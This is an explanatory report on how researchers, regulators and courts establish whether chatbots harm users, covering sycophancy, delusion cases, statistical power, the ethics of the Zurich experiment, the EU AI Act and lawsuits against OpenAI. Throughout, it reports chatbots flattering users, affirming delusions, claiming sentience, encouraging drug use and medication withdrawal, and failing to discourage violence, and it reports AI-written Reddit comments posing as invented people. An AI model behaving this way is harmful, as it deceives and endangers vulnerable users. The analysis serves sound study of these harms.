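The episode is weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs-up clicks alone, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also reported how the model behaved but did not report what happened to the people who used it that weekend.

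Approval also doesn't necessarily push chatbots to flatter more and more. Conlon and Schwardmann sent standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards greater sycophancy in newer ones. Their participants rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Many users may want some agreement but find more of it off-putting. That would limit how far the market pushes sycophancy, but the amount people like could still be more than is good for some of them.

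### Reports of chatbot-linked delusions

Torres was an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. By early 2026, the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 cases of people who came to believe outlandish things over long chatbot conversations, and some families had sued.

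Journalists often call this "AI psychosis", but psychiatrists have been more cautious. *Psychosis* covers hallucinations and disordered thinking as well as *delusions*, which are beliefs a person keeps despite evidence against them. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* uses the phrase only as a descriptive label and makes no causal claims. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a person's existing vulnerabilities interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to make things up, but they call this mechanism provisional.

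Individual cases usually have more than one possible cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice, but drugs had set off the episode. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl who came to hospital with delusions of grandeur and hallucinations. Her parents found thousands of messages from the previous three months, in which a chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she had also had a cold and a week of total insomnia, with a slight fever and confusion, and her doctors tested her extensively for a physical illness.

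A chatbot might contribute to such an episode without starting it. The man might have become manic anyway but accepted treatment sooner if nothing had contradicted his doctors. A chatbot can also contribute by encouraging drug use. Ketamine can make the world seem unreal and might have contributed to Torres's episode, but he reportedly raised his dose on the chatbot's advice.

The content of a delusion doesn't reliably show what caused it. Patients have long built new technology into their delusions, and a 1919 psychiatric paper described people who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. Someone who becomes psychotic today may well talk to a chatbot about it, and may talk for hours because they can't sleep, in which case the long conversations would be a symptom of the psychosis.

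Counting cases doesn't show whether chatbots cause psychosis. ChatGPT had about a billion weekly users by 2026. If one person in 5,000 develops psychosis in a given year for reasons unrelated to AI, that is 200,000 of those users, and many of them will have chat logs full of delusions. A few hundred reports are compatible with chatbots causing none of these illnesses, or with chatbots causing many more that nobody reported. Clinical records are somewhat better, because a psychiatrist has assessed the patient. Olsen and colleagues searched a large set of psychiatric notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, but such a note records a clinician's suspicion about one patient, without a comparison to similar patients who didn't use chatbots.

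Chat logs at least show what the chatbot wrote and when. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, and used a language model to label the messages. The labels matched the researchers' majority judgement about 78% of the time. Well over half of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% they presented themselves as sentient. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times as likely as usual to express it too.

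This is the loop of suspicion and agreement on a very large scale, but it doesn't show that the agreement caused the delusions. The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusional thinking, so there are no unharmed users to compare with. Sycophancy was also common in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, where it did no obvious harm. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message, but people may become romantic in the conversations they already find hardest to leave.

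Some of the failures in the logs are obvious from the chatbot's reply alone, whatever had brought the user to that point. The researchers checked by hand 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about other people. The chatbots discouraged violence in response to only about a sixth of these messages.

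## How much evidence would show that a model does not cause such harm?

Several trials of chatbots have looked for harm without finding it. Using the companion chatbot Replika for three weeks had no detectable overall effect on loneliness, and people who used a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks were no surer of their views afterward than people who used a neutral one. A company might cite results like these as evidence that its own chatbot is safe.

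One sound experiment can show that a chatbot causes harm in one setting, but a claim that it is safe has to hold for every kind of user, topic and length of use. Akbulut and colleagues needed nine experiments to cover three topics in three countries, and the results differed between them. The subjects they say still need testing include mental health, companionship and romance. Testing ten topics in ten countries over three lengths of use would mean 300 settings. Even if the chatbot had no effect in any of them, about 15 would show a statistically significant effect by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

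### How many people does it take to detect a small effect?

In the eight-week field trial, a quietly biased chatbot moved opinions by about 0.034 standard deviations (SD). Suppose researchers wanted to detect an effect of that size by randomly assigning people to the biased chatbot or a normal one, then comparing the two groups' average opinions at the end.

The averages would differ somewhat by luck even if the two chatbots had the same effect. With n people in each group, the typical size of this chance difference, called the *standard error*, is √(2/n) SD. Researchers usually say they have detected an effect if their estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance only 5% of the time. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all trials would miss it, because their estimates would fall a little short. For 80% of trials to detect it, the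 true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. An effect of d standard deviations therefore requires

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

people in each group. For an effect of 0.034 SD, that is about 13,600. Halving the effect quadruples the number.

| True effect (SD) | People per group, one survey at the end | People per group, if earlier answers predict 80% of the variation |
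|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 120 | 24 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 310 |
| 0.034 | 13,600 | 2,700 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 31,400 |

The last column shows how much it helps to measure people beforehand. Most of the differences in opinion at the end of a trial were already there at the start. Researchers who know each person's earlier answers can measure how far the final answer departs from the one they predict. If earlier answers account for a share R² of the variation in final answers, the number of people needed falls to (1 − R²) times the original.

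Velez and colleagues used six earlier measures of each participant's opinion about a universal basic income, which reduced the standard error of their estimate from about 0.04 SD to 0.018 SD. Without those measures, the same precision would have required more than four times as many participants. Even so, if the true effect is 0.034 SD, a second trial of the same size would have only about an even chance of detecting it with a conventional two-sided test.

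Measuring people beforehand helps less with moods that change from week to week, and very little with a severe harm that nobody in the trial has suffered yet.

### Rare and severe harms

Suppose 3,000 people use a companion chatbot for three months and none of them goes to hospital with psychosis. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So the trial is compatible with any rate up to about one in a thousand. Among a billion users, that rate could mean a million hospitalizations in three months.

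Doctors have long used this *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advised surgeons to remember it whenever a published study reports a complication rate of zero. The rule works well for samples of more than about 30 people. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups. If 60 of the 3,000 users had a history of psychosis, the trial could not rule out a rate of one in twenty among them.

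The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. It also assumes that the researchers would have noticed any cases. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thoroughly a study looked for harm and how long it followed people. A survey without a question about hallucinations will probably record none, and a three-month trial can't rule out a harm that takes a year to develop.

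Most severe harms also happen to people who don't use chatbots, so there will usually be some cases in both groups of a large trial. Suppose two in every 10,000 users suffer a particular harm during a trial, compared with one in 10,000 people without the chatbot. To have an 80% chance of detecting this doubling, researchers would need about 235,000 people per group. They could expect about 47 cases among the users and 24 in the other group. The result would depend on roughly 70 people out of 470,000, and a few mistaken diagnoses could change it.

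### Showing that an effect is small enough

No trial can show that an effect is exactly zero, because every estimate has some uncertainty, but a trial can show that an effect is smaller than some limit. In *equivalence testing*, researchers decide in advance on the largest effect they would tolerate, then collect enough data to show that the true effect is very unlikely to exceed it. If only effects in one direction matter, as with harm, statisticians call this a *non-inferiority* test and the limit its *margin*. *Estimated oxygen extraction versus dynamic parameters of fluid-responsiveness for perioperative hemodynamic optimization*, a trial of two ways to manage patients during surgery, used a margin of 10%, for which the calculated sample size was 184 patients.

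Finding "no significant effect" is much weaker evidence. The Replika trial had 183 people, about 90 per group. By the formula above, a trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.41 SD, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. When Zhao and colleagues had people give up AI assistants for two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD. The Replika trial would probably have missed a change that small, even with good baseline measurements.

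A trial can also detect an effect and still show that it is tolerably small. The 95% confidence interval in the basic income trial ran from 0.00 to 0.07 SD. The chatbot would have passed with a margin of 0.10 SD, but the result would have been inconclusive with a margin of 0.05 SD. Velez and colleagues did not set a margin, and anyone who chose one after seeing the result could decide whether the chatbot passed.

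Showing that a chatbot's effect is below a given limit takes about as many people as detecting an effect of that size. For a limit of 0.034 SD, it takes about 10,700 people per group if the chatbot has no effect, and about 43,000 per group if its true effect is half the limit.

Somebody also has to choose the margin, which means judging how much harm is acceptable in exchange for the product's benefits. A developer has an obvious reason to choose a wide margin, and researchers may be tempted to choose one they can afford to test. A regulator seems better placed to choose, particularly after consulting the people who would bear the risk. Different harms would need different margins. A shift of 0.03 SD in opinions about tax policy may not matter much, although Velez and colleagues think effects of that size could matter in a close election. Few people would dismiss a similarly small effect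 on suicides. A margin for the average effect would also fail to protect people whom the chatbot harms while it helps others.

### What researchers may not do

The most direct way to measure a serious harm would be to cause it, but Akbulut and colleagues say that this is not defensible in an experiment on people, so they used made-up funds and supplements and small bonuses. Afterwards, participants had to watch a video explaining the deception and take a quiz to check that they had understood it. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that the consent form for its experiments warned that information in the study might not be accurate. Velez and colleagues built a system that alerted them to unsafe conversations.

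*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) compares experiments like these to medical challenge studies, in which doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers, for example to test a vaccine. Doctors in such studies are supposed to use the lowest dose that works, screen volunteers for health problems, monitor them afterwards and stop the infection from spreading. Experiments on beliefs raise similar problems. Someone who leaves a study believing a conspiracy theory may pass it on to friends who never agreed to take part.

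These protections are right, but they make it harder to measure serious harm. Warnings and small stakes can change how people respond. If researchers correct a false belief straight after the conversation, they can't find out whether it would have lasted a month. Akbulut and colleagues also leave the study of vulnerable groups to future work. If a harm mostly affects people with a history of psychosis, a trial that screens them out may not detect it, however many other people it recruits.

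### The Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran a secret experiment on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, who award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The researchers had a reasonable scientific motive. They wanted to study unpaid people who did not know anyone was observing them.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a preliminary report, describes an experiment that randomly assigned posts to three kinds of AI reply and measured how often each earned a delta, which users award to comments that change their view. Replies based only on the post earned deltas 17% of the time. The rate was 18% for replies that also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. It was 9% for replies from a model trained on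 comments that had earned deltas, and 3% for human replies.

That comparison with humans is weaker than it looks because the researchers randomised posts between kinds of AI reply, but not between AI and human replies. They also dropped posts that somebody later deleted, which left 478 of the original 1,061. If people were more likely to delete a post after a hostile argument, for example, the remaining posts would be unrepresentative.

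The accounts' false identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit let the moderators release them. About 43% claimed some identity for the writer, such as a profession or a personal history, and nearly two thirds appealed to personal experience. The false identities are a scientific problem as well as an ethical one, because nobody can tell how many people changed their minds because of the arguments and how many because of an invented life story.

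The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment had ended. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that they apologised for breaking the forum's rules but said that the topic was important enough to justify it, and that revealing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. They had read every comment before posting it to check that it was not harmful. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sarah Gilbert, who directs a Cornell lab that studies online communities, worried that members would stop trusting that they were talking to people, which would harm the forum.

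The preliminary report says that the university's ethics committee approved the study. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* includes a more qualified account from the university, in which the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. Its advice was not binding. The instructions to the model that profiled users falsely stated that those users had given informed consent. Swissinfo reported that an official named Blonski was concerned about possible breaches of data protection law.

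Secret experiments are sometimes acceptable. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst gives the usual conditions for experimenting without consent. The risk must be no greater than in daily life, the question must be one that no other method can answer, and the knowledge must be worth having. Researchers must also tell participants about the experiment as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would have required the Reddit moderators' permission too, much as a researcher needs a school's permission to study its pupils.

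The Zurich experiment clearly failed some of these conditions. Hurst thinks posing as a trauma therapist probably meant it was no longer low-risk, though she admits she might not have foreseen this as a reviewer. It is less clear whether another method would have worked. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum without experimenting on anyone. That method is much safer, but it relies on raters' opinions of an argument and can't show whether the person who wrote the post would have changed their mind.

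The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but said the risks had been minimal and the findings were important. The researchers then decided not to publish. So the forum's members took part in an experiment without their consent, and other scientists have only a preliminary report and an archive of comments.

### Facebook's news feed

Facebook had caused a similar outcry a decade earlier. For one week in 2012, in an experiment on about 689,000 users, it hid some positive posts from some people's news feeds and some negative posts from others'. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* that people who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words in their own. The researchers argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy when they signed up. Many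 critics replied that hardly anyone who accepts such a policy expects a company to experiment on their mood.

The largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting it takes about 39,000 people per group by the formula above, which is very difficult for a university but easy for a platform. The companies that can best detect small harms can therefore also experiment on people without asking them.

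### Models change before the results arrive

Velez and colleagues began enrolling participants on 22 June 2026, finished their last survey on 1 October and dated their paper 25 November. If a company had to wait for a study like this before every release, each model would arrive about five months late. If it released the model first, most users could have moved on to a newer one by the time the results came out.

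OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o after three days, so nobody could have run a twelve-week trial of it on ordinary users. Researchers can sometimes keep one version running on their own platform, as Velez and colleagues did. But a commercial chatbot's behavior also depends on hidden instructions, memory and safety filters, and a company can change any of these without changing the model's name.

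Harms that develop slowly are the hardest to test for. If emotional dependence takes two years to develop, the people who have it will usually have talked to several models, and researchers may be unable to tell which models contributed. They could still show that the product as a whole is harmful, which might be enough to make a decision about its design but not to decide whether to approve the next version.

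### Releasing a model to some people first

Companies often give a new version of a model to a small share of users before everyone else. If they choose those users at random, the release is also a randomised trial. One per cent of a billion users is ten million people, more than enough to detect a rise in the rate of a harm from one to two in 10,000.

The company would still need to know who had suffered the harm, but it mostly sees what people type and click. That was part of the problem with OpenAI's test of its sycophantic update. Finding out how users are doing a month later would take surveys or medical records, and users would have to consent. The trial would also compare the new version only with the old one, so it would find no difference if both made people equally dependent.

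Some people will object to a staged release for the same reason they objected to Facebook's experiment. The company can reply that it was going to release the new version anyway, so starting with a few people exposes fewer people to any harm and makes the harm easier to detect. This is a good defence of a routine update, but it doesn't justify testing a version that the company already suspects is harmful, or one that it made worse to study the effects. Outside researchers would also need access to the data, since a company has little incentive to publish a bad result.

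### Experiments that nobody planned

Researchers can use outages and bans to study a chatbot's effects without exposing anyone to it. Italy banned ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023. *How generative AI is changing the volume and tone of consumer reviews* (Miller, 2026) describes research that found hotel reviews became fewer, shorter and less opinionated during the ban.

Using a ban this way assumes that reviews would otherwise have stayed much the same, or changed as they did in comparable places without a ban. A public holiday or a change to a review site could break that assumption. Reviews also measure only what people published, so if ChatGPT had been making their wording more opinionated, the reviews would become milder without it even if nobody's view of a hotel had changed. Natural experiments are most useful for outcomes that someone already records for everyone, such as hospital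 admissions. But a four-week ban would probably be too short to show much about a slow harm. It also removes the whole product, so it can't show which version or feature was responsible.

### Reusing results from similar models

Researchers would need far fewer new trials if results for one model also held for its successors. Shen and colleagues repeated their experiment on everyday advice with Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4o, and people's beliefs moved by almost exactly the same amount. This is encouraging, but the repeat had only 115 participants, so it could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between the models.

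A larger comparison gives more reason for caution. Before their field trial, Velez and colleagues had 1,000 people each talk to one of two models or have an unrelated conversation. DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinions about a basic income by 0.56 standard deviations, and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82. Chen and colleagues also found that changing the instructions could reverse which of two models was more persuasive.

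Results from older models can probably show roughly how large an effect to expect and which topics to test first, but they can't show that a new model's effect falls below a strict margin. A sensible compromise might be to run a short trial of each new model, and a full trial only when the short one gives a different result from its predecessor's. This would save a lot of time, but it would miss a model that behaved normally in single conversations and fostered dependence over months.

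### A standing panel of volunteers

A panel of volunteers could agree in advance to use whichever chatbot version researchers randomly assign them and to answer regular surveys. The researchers could then start testing a new version on the day it came out, using years of earlier answers to make their estimates more precise. Panel members would know that the researchers would withhold some details until later, and could leave at any time.

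Recruiting enough people would probably be harder than paying them. Velez and colleagues paid participants $4 for each active week of the eight-week trial and $10 for the final survey. At those rates, two groups of 13,600 people each would cost about $1.1 million, not counting weekly surveys, which is little for a large AI company. But the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters and ended up with 3,160 people in the trial. At that rate, filling the two larger groups would take about 43 million invitations.

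The volunteers also differed from other voters. About 52% were registered Democrats, compared with 39% of all registered voters in the three states, and 83% had voted in 2024, compared with 72%. A chatbot company could recruit more easily through its own app, though researchers would then depend on the company they were checking.

Panels also tend to lose the people who matter most for measuring rare harms, since someone in the middle of a psychotic episode is unlikely to fill in that week's survey. Researchers would have to ask at the start for permission to contact a relative or check medical records if a member stopped answering.

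## How do laws and company safety rules decide that such harm has occurred?

Regulators, companies and courts can't wait for trials with hundreds of thousands of participants, so they usually look for something easier to prove. European regulators can act against a technique that is likely to harm people. AI companies test whether someone could misuse a model to manipulate people, and American courts decide whether a product more likely than not caused one person's injury.

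### The European ban on manipulative techniques

The EU's AI Act prohibits two kinds of harmful influence. Both prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator. Article 5(1)(a) covers an AI system only if it meets four conditions:

1. Somebody has put the system on the market, put it into service or used it.
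2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

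The European Commission's originally proposed ban covered only subliminal techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques. Without that change, the ban would have covered hardly any chatbots.

Article 5(1)(b) instead requires the system to exploit a vulnerability that comes from a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. The system must also distort behaviour in a harmful way, but nobody has to show that it impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, because that ability may already be limited.

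Suppose a companion app's hidden instructions tell the chatbot to make users feel guilty whenever they try to log off. An inspector who reads those instructions has good evidence of a manipulative technique and its aim. If the chatbot had instead learned to do this in training, transcripts would still show the technique, but without instructions that state the aim, the inspector might have to rely on the technique's effect on behaviour. In either case, the inspector would need evidence beyond the files of how people respond to the guilt to judge whether it was likely to cause significant harm.

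Article 5(1)(b) probably wouldn't protect the lonely user from the first section. In its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the European Commission says that loneliness is not a specific social or economic situation, since anyone can experience it. Exploiting someone's loneliness may still break Article 5(1)(a). But both prohibitions concern behaviour, so the Act probably doesn't cover the effect harm to a person who comes to believe a conspiracy theory but doesn't act on it.

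### What the Commission accepts as proof

The Commission's guidelines, published in February 2025, are not binding. They require a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm, but an authority doesn't have to wait until someone is harmed. It can rely on the circumstances of the case, existing scientific knowledge and any available information about how the system affects people in real life.

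The Commission takes this approach from EU consumer law, under which a regulator only has to show that a misleading advertisement was likely to affect an average consumer's decision. It doesn't have to prove that the advertisement changed anyone's purchase or that it would sway a certain percentage of people. An authority could therefore act against a chatbot without a randomised trial, though a trial would strengthen its case.

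A claim about what is likely concerns people in general, so it largely avoids the problem that nobody can observe what one person would have done without the chatbot. But it also makes it easier to overlook a minority whom the chatbot harms. The Commission therefore lets authorities consider specific individuals when a system personalises its influence or mostly harms a vulnerable group.

One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that pushes users into dangerous habits, such as exercising hard without rest or water. Even though the company meant well, the chatbot would be illegal if the company could reasonably expect some users to follow the advice and become seriously ill, and had not taken appropriate precautions.

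The Commission notes that under consumer law, accurate information may also mislead if a company presents it in a way that distorts people's decisions. A loan summary that mentions "just $8,900" in costs could therefore be deceptive even if every sentence in it is true. Whether it broke Article 5 would depend on how much it distorted customers' decisions and how seriously they were harmed as a result.

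The Commission says that the distortion must be substantial and the harm significant, judged by its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and by how vulnerable the affected people are. The eight weeks of quiet persuasion about a universal basic income would probably fall well short. The Commission recognises that psychological harm can build up before anyone notices it, but gives no figure for how much harm is significant.

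The law can also apply when nobody intended manipulation. The guidelines cover a system that learned manipulative techniques because people rated them highly during training. They exclude incidental manipulative behaviour, provided the company took appropriate precautions against significant harm. A case about an update like OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o might therefore depend on both what happened to users and how carefully the company had tested it.

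A company is responsible for harm it could reasonably have foreseen, even if the company didn't look for it, but not for harm from causes outside its control. The Commission gives the example of a user who becomes depressed because of events in their personal life that the company knows nothing about. In practice, it could be very hard to tell that user apart from one whose depression the chatbot caused.

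National authorities enforce the prohibitions, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly, partly because the fines are large. Laboratory research on manipulation remains legal, but the exemption for testing a product before its release doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions.

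### Tests before release

The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for them to show that they do this. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. The others are loss of control over AI, help with cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

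The Code mainly covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers. Developers have to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, evaluate the model, and explain their conclusions to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who breach the underlying legal duties. These rules seem better suited to political influence campaigns than to one person's growing dependence on a companion chatbot.

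Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets *critical capability levels*, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. One exploratory level is specifically for manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*).

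Google based its tests on the method Akbulut and colleagues used in their nine experiments. This method measures *efficacy* (whether the model changes people's minds) and *propensity* (how often it uses manipulative tactics). In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level.

It isn't obvious how large an effect in such an experiment should worry Google. Someone still has to judge whether a model that can sway people's choices between invented funds could also persuade them to do something disastrous. King cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it, and that success in one domain doesn't predict success in another.

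OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from December 2023, had tracked it alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI removed it because it did not meet the framework's criteria, which include a risk of *severe harm*, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations.

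That reasoning works better for a single persuasive conversation than for effects across a very large number of users. If a chatbot caused one extra suicide for every 100,000 of its billion users, 10,000 people would die. Ruling out a rate that low would take a trial of at least 300,000 users, by the rule of three, so a harm severe enough for OpenAI's framework can be nearly impossible to find before release.

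OpenAI has also signed the Code of Practice, committing itself to assess manipulation in Europe a few months after it dropped persuasion from its own framework.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be risky, but made no commitments about them because the company thought the capability was not well enough understood. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. Reviewers can partly check this rule against process harm by reading transcripts, but the rule doesn't limit how far Claude may change people's minds.

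### When is a chatbot more likely than not to blame?

In an American civil case, a person who blames a product for an injury generally has to show that the product was more likely than not a cause. Suppose that 10,000 people use a chatbot for a year and 15 of them are hospitalized with psychosis, compared with 10 in a similar group of 10,000 people who don't use it. About 10 of the 15 users would have become ill anyway, so the chatbot is responsible for the other 5. Nobody can tell which 5 they are. If one of the 15 sues, the chance that the chatbot caused that person's illness is 5 in 15, or a third.

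The general formula uses the *relative risk* (RR), which is how many times likelier the outcome is with exposure than without it:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

In the example, RR is 1.5, and 0.5 ÷ 1.5 is a third. The probability passes 50% only when RR is above 2.

| Relative risk | Probability that the exposure caused one person's case |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
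| 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 80% |

A product can therefore make many people ill without being the probable cause of any one person's illness. If 200,000 of a chatbot's billion users would develop psychosis in a year without using it, a relative risk of 1.5 would mean 100,000 additional cases. None of the 300,000 people who became ill could show by this formula alone that the chatbot probably caused their illness.

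The formula also assumes, among other things, that the relative risk reflects the chatbot's effect on people. If people who are already becoming psychotic spend more time talking to chatbots, a simple comparison of users with non-users will exaggerate that effect.

The person suing must also resemble the people in the study. A relative risk of 1.5 overall might be 3 among people with bipolar disorder and close to 1 among everyone else. In that case, a person with bipolar disorder would have a better claim than a healthy person, even though the company's lawyers will point to the prior illness as the real cause.

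The formula also assumes that the chatbot prevents no illnesses. If it prevented 4 of the 10 illnesses that would have occurred without it, only 6 of the 15 ill users would have become ill anyway, so it must have caused the other 9. The probability of causation would then be 60%, even though the relative risk is still 1.5.

The formula can also mislead when a chatbot makes an illness start earlier. If a chatbot triggers an illness in March that would otherwise have begun in October, the number of cases that year stays the same, so the formula gives a probability of zero even though the person lost seven months of health.

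In the finance experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, about 49% of people strengthened their preference after talking to the chatbot with manipulative instructions, compared with 17% of those who read cards. The relative risk is 2.9, so the formula gives a probability of about 66% that someone whose preference strengthened after talking to the chatbot would not have strengthened it after reading the cards. Using the odds ratio of 4.76 instead would wrongly give 79%.

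The clinical evidence on delusions consists largely of case reports and chat logs, which can't show how much more common delusions are among people who use chatbots. Lawyers can still argue from the person's history, including when the symptoms began, what relatives noticed, and whether doctors can rule out other causes. In California, where many of the cases are, jurors generally decide whether the product was a *substantial factor* in the harm. The product doesn't have to be the only cause, but it normally doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it.

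### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. Their main allegation, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was harmful. Their examples include ChatGPT encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. They also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent.

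The states suing OpenAI rely on consumer protection laws, as Phillips (2026) reports in *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*. Under such laws, an attorney general can often win by showing that a company's claims were likely to mislead customers, without proving that the product injured a particular person. A court can compare what OpenAI told parents with what its employees knew. Evidence about users still matters, because OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT was safe was false only if ChatGPT was unsafe. But evidence of a general risk may be enough.

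Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in October, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The article quotes OpenAI's reply that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. Florida had sued in June, alleging deceptive trade practices and claiming that ChatGPT is a defective product, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Courts in nine states may therefore consider much the same allegations and reach different conclusions. The October suits are at an early stage, and their allegations remain unproven.

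### The families' suits

Families and users who sue OpenAI have to connect ChatGPT to particular injuries. In February 2026, a California judge agreed to coordinate twelve such suits and paused them until the courts could assign a trial judge, as MLex reported in *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege, among other things, that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thinking and told people how to harm themselves. One plaintiff, Allan Brooks, had suspected the chatbot of flattering him but kept talking to it. Lawyers filed four more suits on 14 October and expect them to join the same proceedings.

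Coordinating lawsuits saves time on shared questions, such as whether OpenAI designed GPT-4o carelessly, but helps much less with causation. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man who already had bipolar disorder and alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions. A court would have to consider how his illness might have developed without the chatbot, and the answer would reveal little about a plaintiff with no history of mental illness.

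A single conversation history can raise more than one question of causation. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Their estates have brought separate suits, and his alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss or pause his estate's suit because of her estate's suit in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, without deciding whether ChatGPT caused either death. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he reasoned that whether the chatbot caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide.

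Some of the suits also concern advice that an expert could judge by reading it. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* reports that Bowen Wan reduced her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero before she died. A neurologist could say whether the chatbot's advice was dangerous, but a court would also have to decide whether Wan would have stopped taking the drug without that advice and whether stopping contributed to her death.

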